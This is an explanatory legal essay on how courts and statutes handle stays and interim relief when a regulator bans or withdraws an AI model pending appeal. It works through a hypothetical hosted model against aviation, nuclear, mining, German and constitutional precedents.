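# Stays and interim relief when a regulator blocks an AI deployment pending appeal

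## What interim relief decides when an AI release is blocked

A deployment ban is a government authority's order that forbids a developer to release an AI model or requires it to withdraw one already in use. The developer can usually ask a court to review the ban, but the ban can apply from the day the authority issues it, and the court may need many months to rule. If the ban applies in the meantime, the developer and its customers go without the model, even if the court later finds the ban unlawful. Otherwise, the public is exposed to a model that the authority thought too dangerous to release, even if the court later upholds the ban. Interim relief is the general name for the temporary orders, from a court or from the authority itself, that govern the parties until the case ends.

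Interim orders often settle a dispute, even though in theory they only hold matters in place. The Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that in fast-moving cases the ruling on temporary relief may be the last one that matters, because circumstances change before the court can reach a final decision. It also quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh on the "several-year interim period" that can pass before judges finally decide whether a major federal rule is legal.

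### Stays and injunctions

In a hypothetical case, a company offers a hosted model called Larch, which runs on the company's own servers and which customers reach over the internet. The company can therefore cut off access at any moment. It could not do so with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep. On 1 March a regulator orders the company to shut Larch down. The company appeals, and the court expects to rule in December.

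A stay would suspend the legal effect of the 1 March order. The company could switch Larch back on, although nobody would yet have declared the order unlawful. An injunction orders a person or body to do or not do something. The company might ask the court for a preliminary injunction, lasting until final judgment, that forbids the regulator from fining it for running Larch.

Chief Justice John Roberts drew this distinction in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case reproduced on FindLaw. He wrote that a stay suspends "the source of authority to act", whereas an injunction directs someone's conduct, though he accepted that the practical result can be the same. The difference mattered to Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian asylum seeker, because Congress had barred courts from "enjoining" a removal without clear and convincing evidence that it was unlawful. The Supreme Court held that this bar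 did not cover stays, so Nken had to meet only the traditional, less demanding test. Roberts also explained that without the power to grant stays, judges would have to choose between "justice on the fly" and a careful ruling that comes too late to help anyone. But he added that no litigant has a right to a stay.

For federal agencies, the main source of this power is section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies act and how courts review them. The section lets a reviewing court postpone the effective date of an agency's action, as Frank Chang explains in the *George Washington Law Review*.

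A court needs time to decide whether to grant a stay, and it can suspend the order with a short administrative stay while the judges read the papers. In *United States v. Texas*, a dispute over a Texas immigration law, Barrett (2024) wrote that an administrative stay does not usually reflect the judges' view of the merits. But she added that it is not neutral, because it rests on a "first-blush judgment" about which outcome would do more damage in the meantime. Administrative stays can also last for weeks. Dissenting in the same case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed five from one federal appeals court that had lasted between 41 and 85 days. For Larch, 85 days would run from 1 March to late May.

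An order's label does not always match its effect. *So-Called “Administrative Stays” in Trump 2.0*, a *Texas Law Review* article, argues that some "administrative stays" of executive action are really injunctions, and that judges lack a clear legal basis for them. The article draws on *Dellinger v. Bessent*, a 2025 suit over the president's dismissal of an agency head.

### Four kinds of block

What a stay would give the company depends on what the regulator did. It may have withdrawn Larch after release, banned it before release, restricted it to certain users, or refused an approval that the law requires. Judges often describe interim relief as preserving the status quo, but what counts as the status quo differs across these situations and is sometimes unclear.

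The 1 March order withdrew Larch from service. Barrett noted that some courts define the status quo as the state of affairs before the challenged rule, and others as the state of affairs just before a judge intervened. Larch is in service under the first definition and switched off under the second. Roberts used the first in *Nken*, where he meant the position before the removal order, but the question remains open. In *Labrador v. Poe*, a 2024 case about an Idaho law, Kavanaugh concluded that "each conception of the status quo is defensible", in a passage quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A court that says it is merely preserving the status quo has therefore already chosen which side bears the burden of waiting during the appeal.

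Suppose instead that the regulator had acted the week before launch. Larch would have no customers, and in that sense the status quo would be an unreleased model. But the company was legally free to release it until the order came. A stay would restore that freedom. The company could then release Larch immediately, and it could gain customers who depend on it, which it did not have when the court ruled.

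A restriction takes access from only some people, so in principle a stay would matter only to them. But if the developer cannot tell the groups apart, the restriction can become a full withdrawal. *The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026) describes how a US directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and how the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

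Refusals are the hardest case for a developer. Suppose a statute forbids releasing a model like Larch without a licence, and the regulator refuses the developer's application. If a court suspends the refusal, the developer is back where it was while its application was pending, with no licence and still forbidden by the statute to release the model.

Courts in the European Union have followed this reasoning for decades. In *S v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), the European Commission had refused on medical grounds to hire a man as a temporary typist. The judge at the European Court of Justice declined to suspend the refusal because suspension would not have given the man the job, when only a positive decision by the Commission could. In *Moccia Irme SpA v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), a steel company failed to have the Commission's refusal to authorise state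 aid suspended, because the treaty's general prohibition on such aid would have applied anyway. The General Court's *Alcogroup and Alcodis v Commission* (2015) applied the same rule to companies that wanted the Commission to halt a competition investigation. Similarly, in American law, Congress did not intend the stay power in the Administrative Procedure Act to let a court grant a first licence while the applicant appeals its denial.

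The position is less clear when the product is already on sale. On 23 June 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration refused marketing authorisation for every product the e-cigarette maker Juul then sold in the country (FDA 2024). The next day a federal appeals court entered an administrative stay to give the judges time to consider Juul's emergency motion, according to the order quoted in NACS's *Juul Wins Temporary Stay of FDA Marketing Denial Order*. On 5 July the FDA suspended its own refusal, a step known as an agency self-stay, because it wanted to look at the science again.

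Bloomberg Law's *FDA Stays Juul Marketing Denial Order, More Review Needed* (2022) reported the agency's position that Juul still could not legally market or ship its products. Yet CSP Daily News' *FDA Says It Won’t Enforce Juul MDO While Review Underway* reported that the agency would not enforce the refusal during the review. Juul had already announced that it would keep marketing its products. The two stays thus led the agency to tolerate Juul's sales without authorising them. This helped Juul a great deal because its products were already on the market, but a developer seeking its first approval would have had no existing sales for the regulator to tolerate.

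### The two errors and who pays for them

A court ruling on interim relief does not yet know whether the ban is lawful, so it may suspend a ban that later proves lawful or leave in force one that later proves unlawful. Barrett read the appeals court's order in the Texas case as weighing these two risks, wrongly blocking the state's law and wrongly letting it take effect. Perez makes a similar point about the stop button on an escalator. People get hurt when nobody presses it in an emergency, but pressing it needlessly can also injure riders.

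If the court wrongly suspends a lawful ban on Larch, the developer collects nine months of revenue while most of the harm falls on the public, including people who have never used the model. If Larch were unusually good at breaking into computer systems, the victims between March and December would be the owners of those systems. Customers could also lose if they spent those months building products on Larch and the court then upheld the ban.

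If the court leaves an unlawful ban in place during the appeal, the developer loses revenue and its customers lose a tool their plans may depend on. The public can also be harmed, because a model that helps attackers find security flaws also helps the people who repair them.

Costs of this second kind can outlast the ban. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast and a fall of about 71% in deepwater permits. The spill itself also hurt the region, so the moratorium probably did not cause all of these losses. A district court blocked the moratorium, but the department withdrew it and issued a second one to the same effect. An appeals court then ruled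 that the injunction had applied only to the first. Larch's developer could likewise win a stay of the 1 March order and then receive a new order in April.

Whether a ban is lawful and whether the model is dangerous are separate questions. A regulator may lack the statutory power to ban a model that really is dangerous, in which case leaving the unlawful ban in force protects people. Or it may have the power but be mistaken about the risk, in which case suspending the lawful ban hurts nobody. A judge therefore can't tell from the likely outcome of the appeal how much harm the model would do in the meantime.

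### Who can block a release in late 2026

Who bears the delay also depends on whether the regulator can issue an order itself or must ask a court for one. Perez compares two older American statutes. Federal workplace-safety inspectors have no power to shut a plant themselves, even if workers are in immediate danger. Only a court can order that, at the Labor Secretary's request, so work can continue until a judge acts. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, effective for up to sixty days, when a lawsuit would be impracticable, and the factory owner then bears the delay.

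No American statute gives a federal agency either kind of power over AI models as such. Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, provides for voluntary early government access to the most advanced models, and the same section disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials have instead used export controls, as in the Anthropic directive, and procurement powers, which can keep a company's model out of government work without taking it off the market. They have also asked for delays without ordering them, as in June 2026, when OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model under protest on the basis of voluntary agreements. Such a request is difficult to challenge because there is no order for a court to suspend.

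State laws do little to fill the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report serious safety incidents, but Perez finds no authority in either law to interrupt a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a defined incident, but Congress has not passed it.

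Governments elsewhere have more legal power to stop AI systems. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and national authorities have comparable powers over high-risk systems. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service, and Vietnamese agencies can suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Even so, only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed contained a binding requirement or power to stop anything.

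American disputes so far have therefore concerned withdrawals, restrictions and exclusions from government business. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a licensing scheme in which developers would need approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it through their servers, and conclude that Congress would have to legislate first. Under such a law, a developer who lost before the regulator would be appealing a refusal, and an ordinary stay would no longer make the model available to customers.

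Officials have rarely stopped AI systems. Perez had two language models from rival companies independently code 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, using a fixed set of questions. Of the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm, the system was not stopped in 972 (about 80%), and only 58 ended in an agency or executive order, such as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. The database is more likely to include failures than harms that someone quietly prevented. The coding is also imperfect, since the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in only about 80% of the retained cases, and Perez corrected 5 of 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed.

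## Does a ban stay in force automatically during an appeal?

A default rule determines whether Larch is online before a judge reads the filings. Under some statutes, an appeal automatically suspends the order, which lawyers call suspensive effect. Under others, the order stays in force during the appeal unless a court or the agency suspends it. A compromise is to give appeals suspensive effect unless the regulator formally finds that the danger is too urgent to wait for the appeal, which is called emergency certification.

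If the statute is silent, an American agency's order generally remains in force while a court reviews it. Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the same default for challenges to the acts of EU institutions. The company then has to ask for a stay. Section 704 of the Administrative Procedure Act creates an exception for appeals inside an agency. The Supreme Court explained in *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993) that where no statute requires such an appeal, the agency can require one before a lawsuit only if it suspends its order in the meantime. So if Larch's regulator set up its own appeals board and required the company to go there before suing, it would have to let Larch run while the board considered the case.

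### Workplaces and mines

The US Department of Labor enforces safety law in both ordinary workplaces and mines, but Congress gave the two systems opposite defaults. When a workplace inspector finds a hazard, such as an unguarded machine, the department issues a citation with a deadline for fixing it. The employer has fifteen working days to contest the citation, according to the statute reproduced in OSHA's *Procedure for Enforcement*. Contested cases go to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* notes is independent of the Labor Department.

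The correction period does not begin until the commission enters a final order. The machine can therefore stay unguarded until the case ends, provided the employer contests the citation in good faith and not "solely for delay or avoidance of penalties". Workers can object that the period is too long, but the same section gives them no way to make the duty to correct take effect before the final order.

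Unlike a workplace inspector, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can act without a court order. Under section 817 of title 30 of the U.S. Code, the inspector orders everyone except a few exempt people out of the affected area. The mine's operator has 30 days to apply to a separate review commission, which must offer a hearing "forthwith". In the meantime, neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief. The operator can reopen the area only by removing the danger or winning the case.

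Mining law is more flexible about orders for ordinary violations. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for enforcement* lets the commission suspend many of these orders if it has heard all the parties, the operator is substantially likely to win, and the suspension will not harm miners' health or safety. Appeals courts can grant temporary relief on similar terms. Courts applying the usual four-factor stay test weigh a company's losses against the public interest, but under these rules even very large losses cannot justify a risk to miners.

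Section 817 also covers a condition that is not yet an imminent danger but may become one, and that existing technology cannot effectively fix. The Secretary of Labor must then investigate and offer a public hearing before ordering anyone out of the mine, and the ban on temporary relief does not apply. Some worries about AI models resemble this kind of hazard more than an imminent danger. A regulator might believe that Larch could one day help someone attack a power grid and that no known training method would reliably remove the ability, but not expect an attack soon. Under the mining model, that belief would justify a hearing followed by an order, but not an immediate shutdown.

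The default also affects how quickly each side wants the appeal decided. If Larch stays online during the appeal, the developer earns revenue from every month of delay, and that revenue can be worth more to it than winning. If Larch stays offline, the developer wants a quick ruling, while the regulator can wait because the ban is already in force.

### Aviation certificates

Congress tried to deal with this problem in aviation by combining an automatic stay with short deadlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates of pilots, airlines, repair stations and manufacturers. It must normally give the certificate holder its reasons and a chance to answer first. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. Under section 44709(e) of title 49 of the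 U.S. Code, filing the appeal stays the order.

The stay does not apply if the FAA tells the board that an emergency exists and that safety requires the order to take effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the board to review that claim. The board cannot extend this limit, according to the regulation on FindLaw, and the FAA has two days to reply. An administrative law judge must rule within five days of the request, based on written filings and without a hearing.

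The judge assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true and asks whether a stay would probably compromise aviation safety. Both sides can submit affidavits and other records on whether the emergency finding was proper. If the judge finds no emergency, the holder gets its certificate back until the appeal ends. If the judge agrees with the FAA, the order remains in force, and the holder cannot appeal that ruling to the full board. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Hearing and initial decision or appealable order of law judge* (2011) requires the hearing on the charges themselves to take place within 30 days of the appeal being docketed. The board must finish the whole appeal within 60 days of its filing.

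If the FAA declared an emergency, its order applied during the appeal. Before 2000 the NTSB could not review that declaration, although federal appeals courts could. After Congress added the five-day review, the NTSB at first asked only whether the FAA had abused its discretion. In the Federal Register (2003), the board dropped that test as too deferential, given its own expertise in air safety. But it rejected several commenters' proposal that the FAA have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. The board called an emergency determination "essentially a judgment call" and pointed out that the 60-day appeal already existed to settle the facts.

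In practice the judge assumes the charges are true and asks whether the public could trust the certificate holder to keep flying while the case is heard. The board thought the answer would usually be obvious for a pilot who had refused a drug test or flown while impaired. It wanted a more individual assessment for, say, an airline that had repeatedly promised to fix its deficiencies. Holders often argue that the FAA would have acted faster in a real emergency. The board accepted that this might occasionally matter, but a slow investigation doesn't prove that the danger is small.

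A judge who assumed the allegations were true would concede much more in an AI case than in an FAA case. The FAA typically alleges a past event, such as a drunken flight, and the judge can still consider whether it implies a danger during the next two months. Larch's regulator might allege that the model can break into well-defended computer networks, and a judge who assumed this would have accepted most of the regulator's case for an emergency. An AI statute modelled on section 44709 would work better if the judge assumed only that the reported test results were accurate and decided for herself whether they implied an urgent danger.

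The NTSB also expected its new standard to encourage the FAA to explain why it had declared an emergency, because neither the certificate holder nor the judge can assess the claim without an explanation. The US government gave Anthropic much less explanation in June 2026. According to Perez, officials cited a demonstrated way around Fable 5's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. A judge with five days to rule would have had trouble testing either side's claims.

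Certificate actions are not the FAA's only tool. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 under a separate emergency power.

### Nuclear orders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also distinguishes ordinary orders from urgent ones, but its rules favour the regulator more. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that the recipient of an ordinary order can usually challenge it before it takes effect. Recipients normally have twenty days to answer and demand a hearing. The NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it. It can also do so if the violation was wilful, even when the matter is not urgent.

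The recipient of an NRC order can ask the presiding officer to set aside its immediate effect, and must provide evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff has five days to respond, and the officer then rules, generally within 15 days. The staff has to persuade the officer that "adequate evidence" supports both the order and the need for it to apply immediately. An NRC licensing board defined adequate evidence in 2005 as reliable, probative and substantial evidence that need not amount to a preponderance, so the staff can win on immediate effect even if its case is slightly weaker than the recipient's.

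The presiding officer may not suspend the order while considering the request. According to eCFR's *Orders*, a ruling for the staff is the agency's final decision on immediate effect, while a ruling for the recipient goes to the commissioners, and the order stays in force until they act. If Larch's regulator had the same rules, the company could win before the presiding officer and still be unable to switch the model on.

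An immediate order can last for years, as it did for David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In January 2006 the NRC barred him from the nuclear industry for five years, with immediate effect, alleging that he had deliberately misled it. He never contested the immediate effect. In August 2009 the licensing board ruled in his favour because the NRC had not proved its charge, but by then he had served more than three and a half years of the ban. A jury had meanwhile convicted him of making false statements to the NRC, but its verdict left open whether he had known they were false or had deliberately avoided finding out. The NRC's misconduct rule covered only actual knowledge, so the conviction did not prove the NRC's charge, though it does mean that the ban was not clearly a mistake.

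### German administrative orders

German law gives challenges to administrative orders in any industry suspensive effect by default, meaning the order is put on hold. Under section 80 of the administrative court code (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *VwGO*, 2026), both an objection to the authority and a lawsuit suspend the order. The recipient generally has one month to object and another month to sue after the authority rejects the objection. German law has given citizens a strong claim to judicial protection since the Second World War, and ACA-Europe, an association of administrative courts, describes the constitutional right to take public authorities to court as a response to the Nazi regime.

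The exceptions are broad. An appeal does not suspend tax demands, urgent police measures or decisions that another statute exempts. The authority can also order "immediate execution" in the public interest or in the overriding interest of one of the parties. It must normally justify this in writing, but if delay would threaten life, health or property, it can instead expressly label the order an emergency measure. A German ban on Larch could therefore apply immediately even without a special AI statute.

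The company could then ask the administrative court to restore the suspensive effect. It could ask before filing its lawsuit and, in principle, without a deadline, according to a teaching case from the Universität Trier. The court could impose conditions, demand financial security or restore the effect for a limited period, and it could change its decision later. The presiding judge can rule alone in urgent cases, but section 80 sets no deadline for the court's decision.

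If the company kept the suspension and then lost in the first court, the ban would stay suspended until three months after the deadline for setting out the grounds of the next appeal. The appeal court could extend the suspension. A developer with a weak case might therefore sell a model for most of its useful life before the ban applied.

### When the government may act before a hearing

The US Constitution's due process clauses forbid the government to take liberty or property without fair procedure. They limit how long an order can apply before its target gets a hearing, but they do not always require the hearing to come first. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), city officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and stopped deliveries to the warehouse when the company refused. The company argued that there was no urgency, because the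 poultry would keep for three months in storage. The Supreme Court left it largely to lawmakers to decide whether to require a hearing before bad food is destroyed. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food had been unfit to eat.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) applied similar reasoning to a much less urgent problem. The government had repeatedly seized a food supplement because of misleading claims in a sales booklet, not because it was poisonous. The distributor complained that it had received no hearing before officials found probable cause. The Supreme Court accepted that the seizures could greatly damage a business, but held that a later court hearing was enough where only property was at stake.

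The modern test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a prior hearing. Courts weigh the importance of the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure. Eldridge lost, although a final decision could take more than a year. The Supreme Court thought medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for the initial decision, and claimants who eventually won received back payments.

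Larch's developer could distinguish its case on both points. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities are less standardised than medical examinations, and a developer that wins its appeal usually gets no equivalent of back pay. But the government's interest would be much stronger than its interest in saving money on benefits, particularly if Larch could cause large-scale harm within days.

Two later cases dealt with the delay after the order. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for fifteen days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court held that the test justified acting before a hearing. But it found the lack of an assured prompt hearing afterwards unconstitutional, because the trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a ban with no hearing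 until after a newer model had made Larch obsolete.

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), federal bank regulators suspended a bank president whom a grand jury had indicted. The statute allowed up to 30 days for a hearing and 60 more for a decision. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this 90-day timetable after weighing the harm from delay, the government's reasons for the delay and the likelihood that the suspension was a mistake. The indictment mattered because it showed that an independent body had already found probable cause. A ban on Larch would similarly be easier to defend if an independent laboratory had reproduced the dangerous behaviour than if the regulator had only predicted it.

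A developer can claim these protections only if it has something the law counts as property or liberty. Trainers and bank officers had existing licences or jobs. Mark and Scher advise legislators to specify what entitlement an AI company has to develop a model and when it begins. A company already selling Larch would have a stronger claim than one applying for its first licence.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

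Stricter time limits apply if a ban restrains speech. Maryland once required cinemas to get a censorship board's approval before showing a film. Ronald Freedman showed one without seeking approval, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that, within a brief, fixed period, the censor must either approve a film or go to court, where it bears the burden of proof. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo for the shortest practicable time, and the court must rule promptly. In an earlier Maryland case, a film's distributor had waited four months for the first court decision and six for final victory.

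The Supreme Court set deadlines for these requirements in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), which concerned customs seizures of allegedly obscene imports. The government had to begin court proceedings within 14 days and complete them within 60 days after that. If the same deadlines applied to Larch, the regulator, not the company, would have to sue by 15 March, and the court would have to rule by 14 May at the latest.

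Whether *Freedman* would apply to an AI model is uncertain. The argument that models are speech starts with court rulings on source code, the human-readable form of a program. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a district court agreed that the program was expression. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Mark and Scher think this reasoning probably extends to the algorithms that engineers write and discuss when they train a model.

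They also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write, because the user intends to express something even if software supplies the wording. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar whom they cite, emphasises the reader instead. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its foreign authors may have had no First Amendment rights. On this view, a ban on Larch would interfere with its users' right to read what it produces. Defenders of this position can add that safety rules rarely change only the dangerous outputs, since retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can alter its answers to unrelated questions.

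On the other side, Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment protects a model's weights, its trained parameters. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, because engineers discuss training methods but nobody communicates an idea to another person by listing trillions of parameters. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that the First Amendment also doesn't protect a model's outputs.

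Courts have also upheld restrictions on code that they recognised as partly expressive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it conveyed. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) held that a permit system that applies regardless of the content of speech does not need *Freedman*'s safeguards. So a developer could persuade a court that releasing Larch is speech and still not get the faster timetable.

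The regulator's stated reason may therefore matter more than whether a model is speech in the abstract. If the order cites Larch's ability to break into computers on its own, the regulator has a fairly strong argument that it is restricting what software does. If the order cites written instructions for making a pathogen, the restriction depends on what the text says, and a court is more likely to treat it as a restriction on content. Mark and Scher see a real chance that courts would classify mandatory text-based safety tests as content restrictions too. Such a rule could still survive, because the Supreme Court has accepted national security as a compelling reason for limiting speech, but the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored.

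Bans on publishing research must meet an even higher legal standard. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers fifteen days after the first restraining order. In 1979, a district court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. That restraint lasted about six months, until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. In a case over publishing open weights, even a brief gap in the restraint could likewise make the rest of the case pointless.

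### Larch's first sixty days

Suppose Larch's developer receives the ban on 1 March and files every available challenge on 3 March, and officials take all the time they are allowed. Sixty days after the ban is 30 April.

| Default rule | On 1 March | Next step | On 30 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace citation | Online | None needed, because the time for compliance has not started | Online |
| Mine order for imminent danger | Offline | Prompt hearing, but no temporary relief | Offline, unless the developer has won the whole case |
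| Aviation order, no emergency | Offline | Filing on 3 March stays the order | Online |
| Aviation order, certified emergency | Offline | Judge rules by 8 March | Online if the judge found no emergency, otherwise offline |
| Nuclear order with immediate effect | Offline | Officer rules around 18 March | Offline, unless the officer and the commissioners have both sided with the developer |
| German order | Offline | Objection on 3 March suspends the order | Online |
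| German order with immediate execution | Offline | Court rules, with no fixed deadline | Depends on the court |

On the same facts, Larch could be available for the entire period or for none of it. In the aviation, nuclear and German systems, the outcome depends largely on whether the regulator claims urgency, so the developer's main protection is the review of that claim. If the claim were unjustified, Larch's developer would lose about a week under the aviation rule. Under the nuclear rule, it could lose two months or more, even if the presiding officer recognised the mistake on 18 March.

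The aviation rule also limits the damage if the judge wrongly restores a dangerous model. Larch would run for 55 days, from 8 March until the final decision on 2 May, whereas under the workplace rule it would stay online until December. But the NTSB can meet a 60-day deadline partly because it has specialist judges and decades of experience with pilots and aircraft. A legislature could easily copy the deadline for AI models, but it would also need a tribunal that could assess a model's abilities in that time.

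## The test US courts apply before suspending a ban

If no statute suspends the ban on Larch automatically, the developer must request a stay, normally from the regulator first. Rule 18 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which the Fourth Circuit's *Stay Pending Review* (2025) reproduces, covers cases that go straight from an agency to an appeals court. The developer can skip the regulator only by showing that asking it would be impracticable. Otherwise, it must tell the court that the regulator refused or failed to grant the request, and state any reasons the regulator gave. The developer must also file sworn statements on disputed facts. A panel of judges usually decides, but a single judge can do so in an exceptional case.

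Other statutes send the developer to a district court first. Rule 8, set out in the Second Circuit's *FRAP 8. Stay Or Injunction Pending Appeal*, then requires the losing side to ask the district judge for a stay before asking the appeals court. If the judge let Larch back online, for example, the regulator could ask that judge, then an appeals court and finally the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

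Rulings on these requests can be reversed quickly. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2025) describes a dispute over a law that required companies to disclose their owners. A Texas judge blocked the law in early December 2024. Appeals judges suspended his order on 23 December, and other judges of the same court restored it on 26 December. The Supreme Court suspended it again on 23 January, but by then a second Texas judge had separately put the disclosure rule on hold. Larch's customers could lose and regain the model several times within two months.

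Under section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act (U.S. Code, *Relief pending review*, 2009), an agency may postpone its own action when it finds that "justice so requires", but a court may postpone the agency's action only as far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury. Although the section does not mention the applicant's chance of winning, judges consider it because they usually apply the same test to section 705 requests as to other requests for interim relief.

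### The four factors

The Supreme Court set out the test for stays in *Nken* (2009). A judge considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure others with an interest in the case, and where the public interest lies. Harm is irreparable if a later judgment or payment cannot adequately remedy it.

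The test for preliminary injunctions is very similar. It comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about the US Navy's sonar training off southern California. Environmental groups argued that the sonar injured whales and dolphins and that the Navy should have studied its effects more thoroughly. Lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court found this too lenient and required the harm to be likely. It then lifted the restrictions on the Navy without deciding who was likely to win, because it found that realistic training mattered more than any harm the groups had shown.

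*Nken* calls the first two factors, likely success on the merits and irreparable harm, "the most critical". If the developer will probably lose, a stay mostly delays a lawful ban, and if the developer can recover fully after winning, it can wait for the appeal. But under *Winter*, the public interest can defeat an applicant that satisfies both factors.

The Supreme Court has never given a percentage for "likely", and judges disagree about whether a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weak showing on another. In his *Nken* concurrence, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that courts cannot excuse an applicant from showing irreparable harm because it has a strong legal case, or the reverse. The federal appeals court that covers Kentucky instead balances the factors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's decision in *Forcht Bank, N.A. v. Consumer Financial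 Protection Bureau* (2025). Suppose a judge is certain that the ban will bankrupt Larch's developer but thinks the developer has a 40% chance of winning. Kennedy's approach would rule out a stay, but a judge who balances the factors could grant one.

Kennedy also complained that nobody had given the Supreme Court data on how many applicants who received stays went on to win. Without that data, it is hard to know how well judges predict an appeal's outcome based on a few days of argument.

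### Likely success

Larch's developer could argue that the regulator lacked the power to ban the model, skipped a required procedure or drew an unreasonable conclusion from the evidence. The argument about power has become easier to win. For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute (*Chevron* deference). The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026) includes this among the changes it describes as extraordinary for the field. Without an AI statute, a regulator would probably rely on a law written for another purpose, and a judge no longer has to accept the regulator's reading of that law.

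The Supreme Court noted in *Loper Bright* that judges must still review an agency's factual findings deferentially. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about the storage of nuclear waste, it told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions at the frontiers of knowledge. Predictions about what a new model could help an attacker do arguably fall into this category. So the developer would probably have a better chance of persuading a judge that the statute does not cover Larch than that Larch is safe.

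The regulator must still explain its decision. In *Forcht Bank*, a Kentucky judge considered a rule that made banks share customers' data with other companies. He found it likely unlawful, partly because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had failed to assess the combined effect of four provisions on data security. Larch's developer could make a similar argument if the regulator had tested the model without the filters and monitoring it normally runs with. But the banks in *Forcht Bank* had an unusually easy case, because the bureau had changed leadership and told the judge that its own rule was unlawful.

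Procedural mistakes can also decide a request for interim relief. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government asked the Supreme Court to let it remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while she challenged her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. The Court refused by five votes to four, holding that she was entitled at least to some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. That right came from the statute protecting Federal Reserve governors, so it does not automatically extend to AI companies. If an AI statute gave developers similar protection, a judge could suspend the ban on Larch because the regulator had not let the company respond, without learning much about whether the model was dangerous.

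### Irreparable harm

Lost revenue usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, because the loser of a lawsuit can repay it. But sovereign immunity prevents people from suing the federal government for money unless it consents, and the Administrative Procedure Act permits suits for court orders but not for damages. If Larch earned $10 million a month, its developer would lose $90 million between March and December and could not recover it from the regulator, even if the ban turned out to be unlawful.

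The judge in *Forcht Bank* accepted this kind of argument. The banks would have to spend money preparing for a rule that the bureau was already replacing, and they could not recover it. He treated these costs as irreparable harm even though the banks had not specified the total. The same reasoning should apply to revenue lost to a ban.

Some courts require an unrecoverable loss also to be serious for the business, as federal judges in Washington, D.C., have often held. A loss of $90 million might destroy a start-up, but it would be less than 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. A large developer would have a stronger case if it showed a lasting loss, such as the loss of customers who had rebuilt their products around a rival's model and were unlikely to return.

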